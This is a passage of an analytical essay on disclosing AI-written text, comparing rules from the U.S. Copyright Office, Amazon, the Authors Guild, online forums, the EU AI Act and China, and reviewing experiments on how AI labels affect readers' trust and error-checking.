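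The Copyright Office has in effect only postponed the question of spans until somebody needs the answer, as Judge Kang did for lawyers in California. If a rival copies two pages of the analyst's book, a court may have to decide how much of her expression those pages contain, and a claim to "text and arrangement" on a form won't settle that. Unlike Kang, the Office doesn't tell applicants to keep their prompts and drafts, though an author who expects a dispute would be wise to keep them.

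Applicants for copyright registration have a reason to be honest on the form. The Copyright Office can cancel a registration if the applicant left out essential information, and a court can disregard one if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth.

Courts have so far offered little guidance on text written by people and AI together. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture made by Stephen Thaler's computer system, but Thaler had listed the system as the only author, so the judges had no human contribution to assess.

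### Amazon asks who wrote the first version

If the analyst publishes the book herself through Amazon, the answer for the same text is different. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors to report AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI-assisted content. Amazon introduced this distinction in September 2023, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. Text created by an AI tool counts as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author wrote the text and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, the text is only AI-assisted.

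Amazon's rule therefore depends on who produced the first version, regardless of how much editing follows. Taken literally, it requires an author to disclose a chapter that a model drafted even if the author has since replaced every sentence, but not a chapter that the author drafted and a model reworded sentence by sentence. Two authors could end up with identical pages, and only one would have to disclose AI use to Amazon.

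Classifying a book by who produced its first draft seems arbitrary if the aim is to describe the finished book. But authors are likely to remember who produced that draft, so they can answer the question without comparing versions.

Under Amazon's guidelines, the source of a book's ideas doesn't affect its classification, since an author who brainstorms with a chatbot and writes the text herself has used AI assistance. Any required disclosure goes to Amazon, and the guidelines don't commit the company to passing it on to readers.

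### A mark for books without AI text

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants booksellers to label AI-generated books and has campaigned for disclosure laws since 2023. Meanwhile, it licenses a mark for human-written books. Under its *Human Authored FAQ*, an author may use the mark if AI generated or modified no more than a trivial amount of the text. The Guild borrows this test from the Copyright Office, but uses it to accept or reject whole books rather than to decide which parts an applicant must exclude from a copyright claim.

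A book can qualify for the mark if its author used an AI-made index or spelling and grammar tools that change individual words, but not if AI rewrote full sentences. The analyst's introduction alone would therefore disqualify her if the model changed more than a trivial amount of it, even though Amazon would let her publish it without disclosing the use of AI.

The Guild is less definite about ideas. It allows brainstorming "only at a very high level", and regards using AI to develop characters or a plot as outside the spirit of the programme, even if none of the AI's words appear in the book. That concern is sensible for a novel, because the plot is a large part of what the author contributes. But the mark's definition covers only text, so it is hard to see how the Guild could enforce its limits on ideas.

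According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, the Guild's certification mark has been open since March 2026 to any author with a book published in the United States. The Guild relies on a signed promise from each author because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It also verifies authors' identities, limits how many new titles each can register in a year and threatens false claimants with legal action. It compares this to publishing contracts, in which authors routinely promise that a book is their own work and publishers rarely check.

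An author can make this promise without working out which passages AI wrote, because she only has to know that AI did almost nothing. But readers learn nothing about books without the mark, which may be written by AI, lightly polished by AI, or written by people who never applied for it.

### Forums that set machine text apart

LessWrong, a discussion forum with many posts about AI, comes closer to span-level disclosure than any of these publishers. In 2026 it added "LLM content blocks" to its editor. A block encloses part of a post, names the model in a header and sets the text in a different typeface. In one block in the announcement, Anthropic's model Claude describes the new features, in text it inserted into the draft itself. A block is clear and takes seconds to add for output like this, which nobody claims to have reworked.

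But authors must use blocks for much more than unedited output. The policy covers:

- text that a model wrote entirely;
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited;
- text that a person wrote and a model then "substantially" edited.

Authors don't have to disclose text that a model edited lightly, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help, as long as they put these in their own words. Computer code is also exempt.

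The moderators want posts to work as testimony. If a reader asks an author why she is confident of a claim, the moderators don't want her to reply that a model wrote the sentence and that, on rereading it, she isn't confident at all. This is also why they distrust AI editing, which can change the meaning without the author noticing, as happened when AI polished the lawyer's memo.

The policy's weak point is the word "substantially", which the moderators explain in a footnote: "We'll know it when we see it." In a comment on the announcement, one researcher described dictating a full draft, having a model clean it up in his style and then editing the result. He thought the rules required him to put several of his popular posts entirely in blocks. The moderators disagreed, saying that they regarded this as transcription with light editing and that the posts didn't trigger their AI detector.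 One moderator put the limit somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

That rule is easier to use than the footnote, but it isn't the one in the policy. It also makes the detector part of the definition, at least in practice, because LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score too high outside the blocks. An author whose reworked text passes the detector has little reason to mark it, however it was produced.

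Another commenter objected that good writing by people and models together "almost never has the form of clearly distinct" human and AI blocks. A moderator agreed that the feature doesn't fit such cases well, but worried that more categories would make it harder to understand. For now, anyone who posts a heavily co-edited passage has to put all of it in a block. Readers can't tell whether the model supplied the argument or only the phrasing, so the label is less informative there than around Claude's demonstration.

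Some readers missed the labels. In comments on a later version of the page, LessWrong users complained that they could barely tell the typefaces apart, and one had thought the block ended after its first paragraph. Another reads the site through a feed reader that drops the formatting. The moderators had deliberately made the blocks discreet to avoid implying that AI text is unwelcome.

web-platform-tests, an open-source project that maintains shared tests for web browsers, has a stricter version for its discussions. Under web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, contributors must keep AI-generated content out of the main text of a comment and put it, clearly labelled, in a collapsible section. Quotation is a good model for this, because quoted words are supposed to stay as they were. For the code itself, the project only encourages contributors to describe any significant AI use in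 the message that accompanies a change.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used to require authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. On July 3, the EA Forum (2026) dropped that rule and began scanning posts with Pangram's detector, which NeurIPS and the cancer researchers' association had used. Depending on its score, a post gets no label or is labelled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written".

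Under the old rule, the moderators had seen some people disclose AI use when they had only done research with it or hadn't used it at all. Others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially and stood by it. A scan at least treats everyone alike. To avoid depending on exact scores, the moderators chose broad bands, and thresholds that let small amounts of AI text through.

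They found the detector "remarkably accurate" but give no figures, and it isn't obvious what they could have checked it against for co-edited posts. The policy still recommends one kind of co-editing, in which an author and a model turn spoken notes into bullet points, then an essay, then bullets again. An author who works like this can save a draft, see which label it will get and revise until the label changes. The label then reflects how the detector classifies the final wording, which may have little to do with how the author and the model shared the work.

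### How much AI text do newspapers disclose?

Newspapers rarely label AI use at all. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The AI detector Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed.

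False alarms can't explain much of this. Jabarian and Imas's audit found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 150 false alarms, but Pangram flagged around 17,000 articles. Some of the people behind the study work for Pangram, which is a reason for caution, but a competing detector matched Pangram's results on 88% of 1,000 test articles. Most of the mismatches were articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, probably because the two detectors treat mixed text differently.

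AI text was more common at smaller papers, making up 9.3% of articles at those with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any subject. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, 4.5% of opinion pieces were flagged for AI text, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Prominent guests wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

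Russell and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged articles for disclosure of AI use and looked up each newspaper's AI policy. Seven articles disclosed AI use. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. The researchers could find no public AI policy for 186 of the 200. Twelve of the remaining 14 newspapers allowed AI and two banned it.

These figures don't show that the other 193 authors concealed anything they had a duty to disclose. Russell and colleagues stress that they can't infer what the AI did in a mixed article, only that some segments look human and others don't. A reporter might have pasted in a generated summary or had a model smooth some of her own paragraphs.

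Checking is a bigger concern than labelling. Russell and colleagues found invented or unsupported claims in 41% of the articles they examined that were classed as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in articles classed as human. Any editing before publication hadn't removed these claims.

### Europe exempts text that somebody has checked

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether published text needs a visible AI disclosure depends on that editor's work. Article 50 requires AI providers to add machine-readable marks. It separately requires deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use AI systems, to visibly disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

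This duty does not cover fantasy novels or most advertising. In its July guidelines, the European Commission also excludes texts that circulate only inside an organisation, so the leakage report needs no label while only the board sees it. If the company puts the report on its public website, its subject would surely qualify as a matter of public interest, since the Commission includes public services and environmental protection in that category.

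Even then, the company can leave the label off if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined the substance of the text, or a responsible editor with power to change or reject it has exercised that control. Checking the facts is the minimum.
2. A named person, organisation or office holds editorial responsibility, and the public can easily find out who and how to contact them.

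The company can publish six pages of model-written text without a label if the head of department properly checks the report's figures and reasoning. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough.

The exception also lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes to the text after the editor has signed off. Suppose the head of department approves the report on Monday, and the analyst uses a model to tighten the prose on Tuesday. If the model changes the substance, the company must have somebody review the text again or label it.

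The Commission doesn't define "substantive" for this purpose, but its discussion of the providers' marks offers a guide. Providers don't have to mark standard editing, meaning grammar corrections and minor stylistic changes, but they do have to mark paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning. The Commission also treats AI translation as a minor alteration, while Amazon counts it as AI-generated however good it is. Single words and source code need no mark either, so this duty doesn't cover software development, the field with the most detailed span-level records.

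The exception is valuable because it spares everyone from deciding who wrote what. The publisher only needs to know that a competent person checked the final text, and it has a reason to arrange the check because checked text needs no label. For a newspaper with real editors, encouraging this check is probably more useful than encouraging a record of who wrote what.

Readers can't tell from a missing label whether people wrote an article, a model wrote it and an editor checked it, or the publisher is breaking the law. They also can't see how thorough the check was. Much depends on whether regulators ask publishers for evidence. Publishers would have reason to take such a request seriously, because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies.

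Where a label is required, it mostly applies to the whole document. The Commission wants readers to see it at the start of the text. In one of its examples, AI has altered only parts of a health article on a lifestyle website, but the Commission doesn't say whether the publisher must show which parts.

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the practical details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on June 10. Deployers that sign the code agree to use an official EU icon or an equivalent label, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Those that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

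The duty to label published text applies to anything published on or after August 2, 2026, even if a model wrote it earlier. A recent amendment to the Act gave providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the exception more strictly or more loosely than the Commission does.

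### China labels the output at its source

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, apply first to the company that runs the model. Chat and writing services must attach a visible notice, in words or as a symbol, to the text they generate. The notice can go at the beginning, at the end, at a suitable point in the middle, or prominently around the text on the screen. The services must also write a hidden label into the metadata of the files they produce.

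The measures don't require a notice in the middle of a document to show where the machine's text starts and stops, so it need not amount to span-level disclosure. Unlike Europe's rules, they have no exception for reviewed text, and they set no point at which human editing ends the duty to label.

People who post AI-generated content online have to declare it. Platforms then check the metadata and sort posts by the strength of the evidence. A post counts as AI-generated if it has a hidden label, possibly AI-generated if only its author has declared it, and suspected if it only shows signs of AI. These grades are sensible because they tell readers what evidence the platform has, and Western rules mostly lack them.

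The system works best for text that goes straight from a chatbot to a platform. The hidden label, like a C2PA record, does not carry over when someone copies a paragraph into another document. The measures also let a service provide text without the visible notice if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling, provided the service keeps a log for at least six months.

### The same paragraph under seven rules

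A paragraph of about a hundred words on why leakage rose could end up with the same wording whether a model drafted it and the analyst rewrote most of it, or the analyst drafted it and a model rewrote most of it.

| Rule | Model drafts, analyst rewrites | Analyst drafts, model rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Copyright Office | She claims her changes if they are creative enough, and excludes the rest | She claims what is still perceptible of her own writing, and excludes the rest |
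| Amazon | She reports it | Nothing to report |
| Authors Guild | No mark if more than a trivial amount of AI text remains | No mark |
| LessWrong | In a block | In a block |
| EA Forum | Depends on the detector's score for the whole post | Depends on the detector's score for the whole post |
| EU, for a publisher | No label if a competent person checked the final text and someone takes editorial responsibility | The same, so a check before the model's rewrite doesn't count |
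| China | Label | Probably a label |

Of the seven, only Amazon clearly gives opposite answers for the two histories. LessWrong's rule depends on whether the model did much of the writing at any stage, regardless of the order. Only the Copyright Office tries to credit the analyst for part of a paragraph, but its answer would be the hardest for her to predict.

Under the European rule, unlike the others, human review can remove the need for a label even if the text doesn't change. If a leakage engineer checks the paragraph against the meter data and approves it as it stands, the company may no longer need to label it. The same check would make no difference on LessWrong, because the words would still not be the author's own.

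An answer under one rule doesn't determine the answer under another. If the analyst had noted only "AI-assisted" for Amazon, she couldn't tell from that what to exclude from her copyright claim or whether the company's website needs a label. To answer under all the rules, she would need the first draft, the later versions and the date someone last checked the facts.

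## How do readers treat text that is labelled as machine-written?

If the water company publishes the leakage report with an AI label, a reader might think less of the analyst, think less of the report, or doubt its explanation of the leaks. These reactions don't always occur together. In experiments, disclosure has usually lowered people's opinion of the writer. It has had a smaller and less consistent effect on their ratings of the writing, and in one large test it made no measurable difference to whether a message changed their minds.

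### Trust in the writer

The broadest evidence on trust comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants and that students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

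Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, later tested a written document. Ninety-four people imagined that they worked at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Those who also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from the others, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. Dismissing a colleague is an unusually unsympathetic use of AI, though, and the analyst would probably lose less trust by disclosing AI use in a report on leaking pipes.

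Disclosure also made the director seem less typical, less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first see him as atypical, which leads them to question his effort and sincerity. This order is still a hypothesis, because they measured these impressions but didn't vary them separately. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as using AI becomes ordinary.

A reader can think the analyst took a shortcut and still think the report is good. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* describes three experiments and a field survey that compared people who created something with AI to people who did so with another person. Participants didn't reliably rate the work differently, but they judged the creators who had used AI more harshly.

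### Opinions of the text, and belief in it

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that disclosing AI also lowers readers' ratings of the work itself. They ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, as Dolan (2026) recounts in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. They kept each poem or story the same and varied whether readers believed that AI had written it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when AI was disclosed, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried different genres, viewpoints and characters, and gave the software a name and a gender, but nothing reliably removed the effect.

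*Know Your Author* (2026) reports that an AI label had no reliable effect on how readers evaluated two short stories, although they assumed that someone had spent far less time on a story with the label. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight penalty, so it doesn't really contradict a drop of about 6%.

A lower rating may also matter less than it seems. Abel asked 654 people to assess the opening of a story and then say how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish it. They rated the story lower if the label named AI, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much money and work to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

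*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested whether an AI label changes how people judge an article, using a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw the label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike doesn't help readers tell them apart. Labels may even make that harder. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so, a surprising result that needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

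Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting an expert AI model, others saw a label crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

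Other experiments on persuasion have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI. But people may still be persuaded by an argument they rate as less persuasive. A board member who sees the label on the leakage report could think a little less of the analyst and still believe her account of why the pipes leak.

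### Do people check more carefully when they know the source?

Labels could still be worthwhile if they made people look harder for mistakes. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 297 people who had studied computer science. Each person edited three abstracts, which were either the published ones or versions GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Within each group, some knew the source and some didn't. Three reviewers who didn't know the source then compared each edited abstract with the published one. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted their version.

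| What the author received | Average edit, in characters | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstract, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human abstract, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI abstract, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI abstract, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When authors didn't know the source of an abstract, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI drafts than in the human ones, and found the AI drafts more readable. Knowing that a draft came from AI didn't lead authors to edit it more. If anything they edited it less, though that difference could easily be chance. So even if smooth machine prose discourages editing, as it may, these results don't show that disclosure helps. Disclosure clearly changed only how authors treated the human drafts, perhaps because they were reluctant to rewrite a colleague's work.

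The number of characters changed is a poor measure of care, since adding "not" can correct a serious error in a legal memo. The informed authors' AI abstracts did slightly better with reviewers, though the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.081). This might mean that their edits were better chosen. Experience may matter more than the label. When the source was hidden, authors with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Hazra and colleagues also didn't measure whether authors caught false claims, which would matter most to somebody checking the leakage report.

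Prajod and colleagues' experiment was more encouraging. They had people read short news articles and offered them tokens to reveal the source behind each one. Readers checked the source of 31% of the articles without a disclosure, 42% of those with a one-line disclosure and 46% of those with a longer one. In interviews, though, more readers said they had checked because the topic interested them than because they had doubts. Everyone also read the undisclosed articles first, so practice with the tokens may explain some of the increase. And a token revealed only the name of a news organisation and a headline, so using one involved much less than comparing an article with its source.

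### Longer labels and highlighted sentences

Few experiments vary how much a label reveals, and one of them, by Prajod and colleagues, had only 34 readers in the final analysis. It compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a longer one that listed what the AI had done, stated that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. With the longer disclosure, trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale from 3 to 15, while trust in political articles hardly changed. Half of the readers would subscribe to the news outlet when it disclosed nothing, 44% when it used the one-line version, and 28% when it used the longer one.

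The longer label may have done worse partly because it disclosed more AI involvement. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the longer one also mentioned structuring and fact-checking suggestions. Still, 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the longer version, so the label people ask for seems to differ from the one that keeps their trust.

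Six more people took part, but the researchers excluded them for missing or skipping a disclosure that the instructions had told them to read. Ordinary readers would presumably skip more. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, describes how a label can fail because it is long and people scroll past it, or because it is short and leaves them searching the article for signs of AI. Many of the readers suggested a short notice that opens to show more, which would suit a document with a detailed record behind it.

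Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, came closest to testing span-level disclosure. They recruited 261 people in Japan and used 18 texts of about 20 sentences each, from apology letters to encyclopedia entries. The procedure had three steps:

1. Participants read a text and rated its fictitious author on qualities such as trustworthiness and competence.
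2. The software announced that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and highlighted that share of the sentences.
3. Participants rated the author again and explained any change.

Readers rated the author lower on every quality as the software highlighted more of the text. Trust fell most in personal writing, such as letters to friends. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology when only 10% of it was highlighted. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

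A model had written all the texts, and the software chose at random which sentences to highlight. Readers still found meaning in the highlighting. One thought the AI had handled the technical side of a text and the human the emotional side. Another thought a story would have been shallow without the AI's additions. If people can so readily explain random marks, they probably won't notice when a writer or a detector has marked the wrong passages. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises a similar concern about pictures of faces, since viewers showed no clear sign that they could tell generated faces from real ones.

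Nakano and colleagues always showed the percentage and the highlighting together, so their results can't separate the two effects. They also asked readers about the author rather than particular sentences. They point out that a highlighted sentence might contain the main argument or a minor detail, but both count equally toward the percentage. They call the percentage "blunt" and would prefer a description of what the AI did, such as correcting grammar.

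Such descriptions haven't helped much in other experiments. Ober reports that trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. In the experiments on creative writing, readers judged a person who had used AI as a tool as harshly as they judged AI alone. But the most common explanation Nakano and colleagues' readers gave was that the AI had played an appropriate supporting role, which appeared in 183 of 929 comments. Most of those comments came from readers who had seen less than half of the text marked.

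No published experiment seems to have compared how well readers find errors in the same co-edited document when it carries a document-level label, a percentage or marked spans. People who recommend span-level disclosure to help readers are therefore mostly guessing how readers would use it.

### What readers assume about unmarked text

If the analyst marks pages 3 and 4 as machine-written, the board may read the other pages less critically. Misinformation researchers call the equivalent problem the implied truth effect. When fact-checkers flag some false headlines, people become more inclined to believe the unflagged ones.

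Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether putting AI labels on some pictures makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of those six images, and a third group saw no labels. The labels reduced people's belief that the events in the labelled pictures had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and increased that belief for the unlabelled pictures by about 0.05 standard deviations. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, in two experiments with 11,044 people.

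This extra belief is partly justified. In the German experiment, six of the 12 pictures involved AI, but only three of the nine without a label did, so an unlabelled picture was more likely to be authentic. Readers would still be wrong to treat it as certainly authentic, or to assume that whatever accompanies an authentic picture is true. People do seem to confuse a picture's authenticity with the truth of the claim that accompanies it. In the larger study, a label on an AI-generated image made people less willing to believe the post even when its claim was true.

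These experiments used pictures on social media, so we can only infer how far their results apply to spans of text. The effect could be stronger in a document, because a writer who marks pages 3 and 4 as machine-written appears to have checked the whole report and cleared the rest. It could also be weaker, because the marks may lower the reader's opinion of the writer and make every page less credible.

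Readers may give more weight to an explicit statement that a person wrote a text than to no statement at all. When Nakano and colleagues' software labelled a text as 0% AI, some readers raised their opinion of the author's skill and sincerity, although a model had written every word. In the leakage report, a similar label on the introduction could lead readers to check it less carefully, even though the analyst may well have copied a wrong figure into it herself.

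### Why an honest writer may lose out

A writer who has read this research has a reason to say nothing. In simplified terms, silence is the better bet if

*p* × *E* < *D*

where *D* is the trust she loses by disclosing, *E* is the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and *p* is the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure costs her 18 points of trust and exposure costs 30. Exposure is much worse, but she still does better by staying silent unless the chance of it is above 60%. For a paragraph that she and a model have both reworked, the chance is probably far lower, because nobody can easily prove that a mark is missing.

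*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* reports that writers tend not to disclose AI use, contrary to what readers expect. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, suggests that writers' fears about disclosing may be justified. The penalty for disclosing may also help explain why so few people declare AI use in Canada's Federal Court and in journals. Schilke and Reimann warn that a disclosure rule without proper enforcement burdens the people who obey it, while those who ignore it keep their reputations.

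Span-level disclosure also tempts authors to choose a rule that highlights less text. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, readers judged the author more harshly when more of the text was highlighted. An analyst who follows an any-involvement rule would therefore look worse than one who marks the same report under a source-of-claim rule, although neither would be lying.

The first of several replies to this is that being caught using AI damages trust more than admitting it. Schilke and Reimann therefore conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), written for a general audience, that openness may be the better policy. They suggest that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply with a disclosure rule if organisations enforce it strictly, with tools such as AI detectors. That could work for someone who submits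 a chatbot's essay unchanged, but it is much less convincing for co-edited text, where detectors perform badly.

Some loss of trust may also be deserved. The experiments usually hold the text constant, which makes any drop in ratings look like prejudice, but readers outside the laboratory don't know whether the labelled text is just as good. Russell and colleagues found far more unsupported claims in newspaper articles that a detector classed as AI-generated than in those it classed as human, so a reader who sees only "AI-generated" has some grounds for caution. The label is unfair to an analyst who has checked every figure, because someone who checked nothing gets the same one.

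Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to fade if AI use comes to seem typical, and they recommend that workplaces treat it as normal. Raj, Berg and Seamans found a penalty in data collected between March 2023 and June 2024, when AI writing was newer to most readers, and *Know Your Author* found no reliable penalty two years later. The stories, samples and methods differed, so these results don't establish a trend. Familiarity may not be enough to remove the penalty, since Ober reports that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

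If nearly everyone disclosed AI use, no single writer would stand out, and writers should lose less trust for being honest. Readers would then learn very little from a document-level label. Marked spans could still show how pages differ in their use of AI, but only if writers no longer expected to lose trust for every extra line they marked.

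## What should disclosure let an overseer do, and does marking spans help?

The water company's board can do more with a disclosure than an ordinary reader can. It can send the leakage report back, ask the analyst for her drafts, or have an engineer recheck the figures. Judges, regulators and prosecutors have stronger powers. All these overseers need information that helps them decide what to do next, and what they need differs for each of the six purposes in the opening section.

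The table compares five ways of supplying it. One of them, a verification record, lists who checked which claims in a document and how they checked them, regardless of who wrote the claims.

| Purpose | Document-level statement | Marked spans | Process record | Certification | Verification record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | A general warning | Useful if marks are few and marked text is riskier | Can show where a wrong figure came in | Gives someone a reason to check | Shows what nobody has checked |
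| Fixing responsibility | Names a tool at most | Point to a machine, which can't answer for anything | Can show who gave instructions and who approved the result | Names the person who answers | Names whoever checked each claim |
| Giving credit | Very rough | Cover wording only | The best evidence, though someone must interpret it | Little help | Covers checking only |
| Protecting confidential material | May name the outside company | Cover the reply, not the prompt | Shows what went in, but is another copy of it | A useful promise | Little help |
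| Keeping testimony authentic | Can rule AI out | Miss words that AI removed | A recording of the witness is best | The witness can be held to it | Little help |
| Tracing what AI did | Shows only that someone used it | Miss actions, deletions and influence | The main source | Names who answers for the system | Shows which actions someone reviewed |

If a figure on page 3 is wrong, the board gains little from learning that AI wrote the page, since it can't discipline a model. The board needs to know who asked for the page and who let the figure through, and those may be different people.

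When disclosure is used to assign credit, the evidence needed depends on who is assigning it. Copyright officials care about expression, so marked wording is at least relevant to them. An employer deciding whether to promote the analyst would care more about her judgement, and her best decision may have been to cut a bad section, which leaves no text to mark.

Confidentiality is different because keeping more records can do harm. A log of the analyst's prompts would show whether she had pasted in customers' names, but it would also contain any names she had pasted.

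A verification record is useful for several of these purposes but unsuitable for a witness statement. If the statement says the van took the corner at speed, investigators might confirm this from tyre marks, but it still might not be what the witness remembers.

### How much can marks help someone who is looking for errors?

The best argument for marking spans is that an overseer rarely has time to check everything. If machine-written passages contain more errors, marks should help the overseer choose where to start.

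Suppose a document has 100 pages and the checker has time to read ten. Pages written by people average one error per ten pages, while pages written by a model average five per ten pages. The checker finds every error on the pages she reads.

| Machine-written pages | Errors in the whole document | Errors found on ten random pages | Errors found on ten marked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.4 | 5 |
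| 50 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 90 | 46 | 4.6 | 5 |

Marking spans more than triples the number of errors the overseer finds when the model wrote ten pages, but when it wrote 90, she does almost as well by checking pages at random.

The general formula is short. Let *m* be the machine's share of the document and *r* the number of errors on a machine page for each error on a human page. An average page then has *mr* + 1 − *m* times as many errors as a human page, so a marked page has this many times the errors of an average one:

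advantage = *r* / (*mr* + 1 − *m*)

With *r* = 5, the advantage is 3.6 when *m* is 0.1 and 1.09 when *m* is 0.9. A worse model would raise *r*, but the advantage can't exceed 1/*m*, which is 1.11 for a document that is 90% machine-written.

The marks are also useless, whatever share the machine wrote, if people and machines make errors equally often, because *r* is then 1. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the checker should start with the unmarked pages. Suppose the human pages still have one error per ten pages but the machine pages have one per twenty. In a document with 90 machine pages and ten human pages, the human pages would have nearly twice as many errors as an average ten. So even when a machine has written nearly everything, marks could direct the checker to the few human passages, provided she had good reason to think people made errors more often.

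She would therefore need an estimate of *r* for the kind of text she is reviewing. In Russell and colleagues' newspaper study, unsupported claims were about eight times as common in articles classed as AI-generated, which suggests a high *r*. But that study used a detector to classify whole articles, and the ratio could be quite different for passages in a report that an expert has edited.

Co-editing also raises *m*. The model tightened nearly every sentence of the leakage report, so a last-rewrite or any-involvement rule would mark almost all of it, and the advantage would be close to 1. A source-of-claim rule might mark less, but someone would have to study each claim's history before the checker could start.

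### When AI writes 90% of the text

Software at the leading AI companies is already in this position. Anthropic's model Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*, the company's June report on AI's part in its own research. By October 26, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell stock to the public, the share was over 90%. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade report on the filing, also gives the 90% figure.

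In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported such claims from engineers at both companies. Span-level marks would cover every line of those engineers' code.

The shares are hard to compare because code that engineers write, code that they merge and code that is still in use are different quantities. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying Claude's share is "90%-plus", and a headline in The Decoder about the June report also gives over 90%, but the report's figure for merged code is over 80%. A company also needs a rule for counting lines that both a person and a model have edited.

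Suppose Claude writes 1,000 lines and an engineer then changes one word in each of 150. The code is 100% Claude's if each line is credited to its first author, but 85% if each line is credited to whoever changed it last. A ten-point difference between two published shares could therefore come entirely from how lines were credited.

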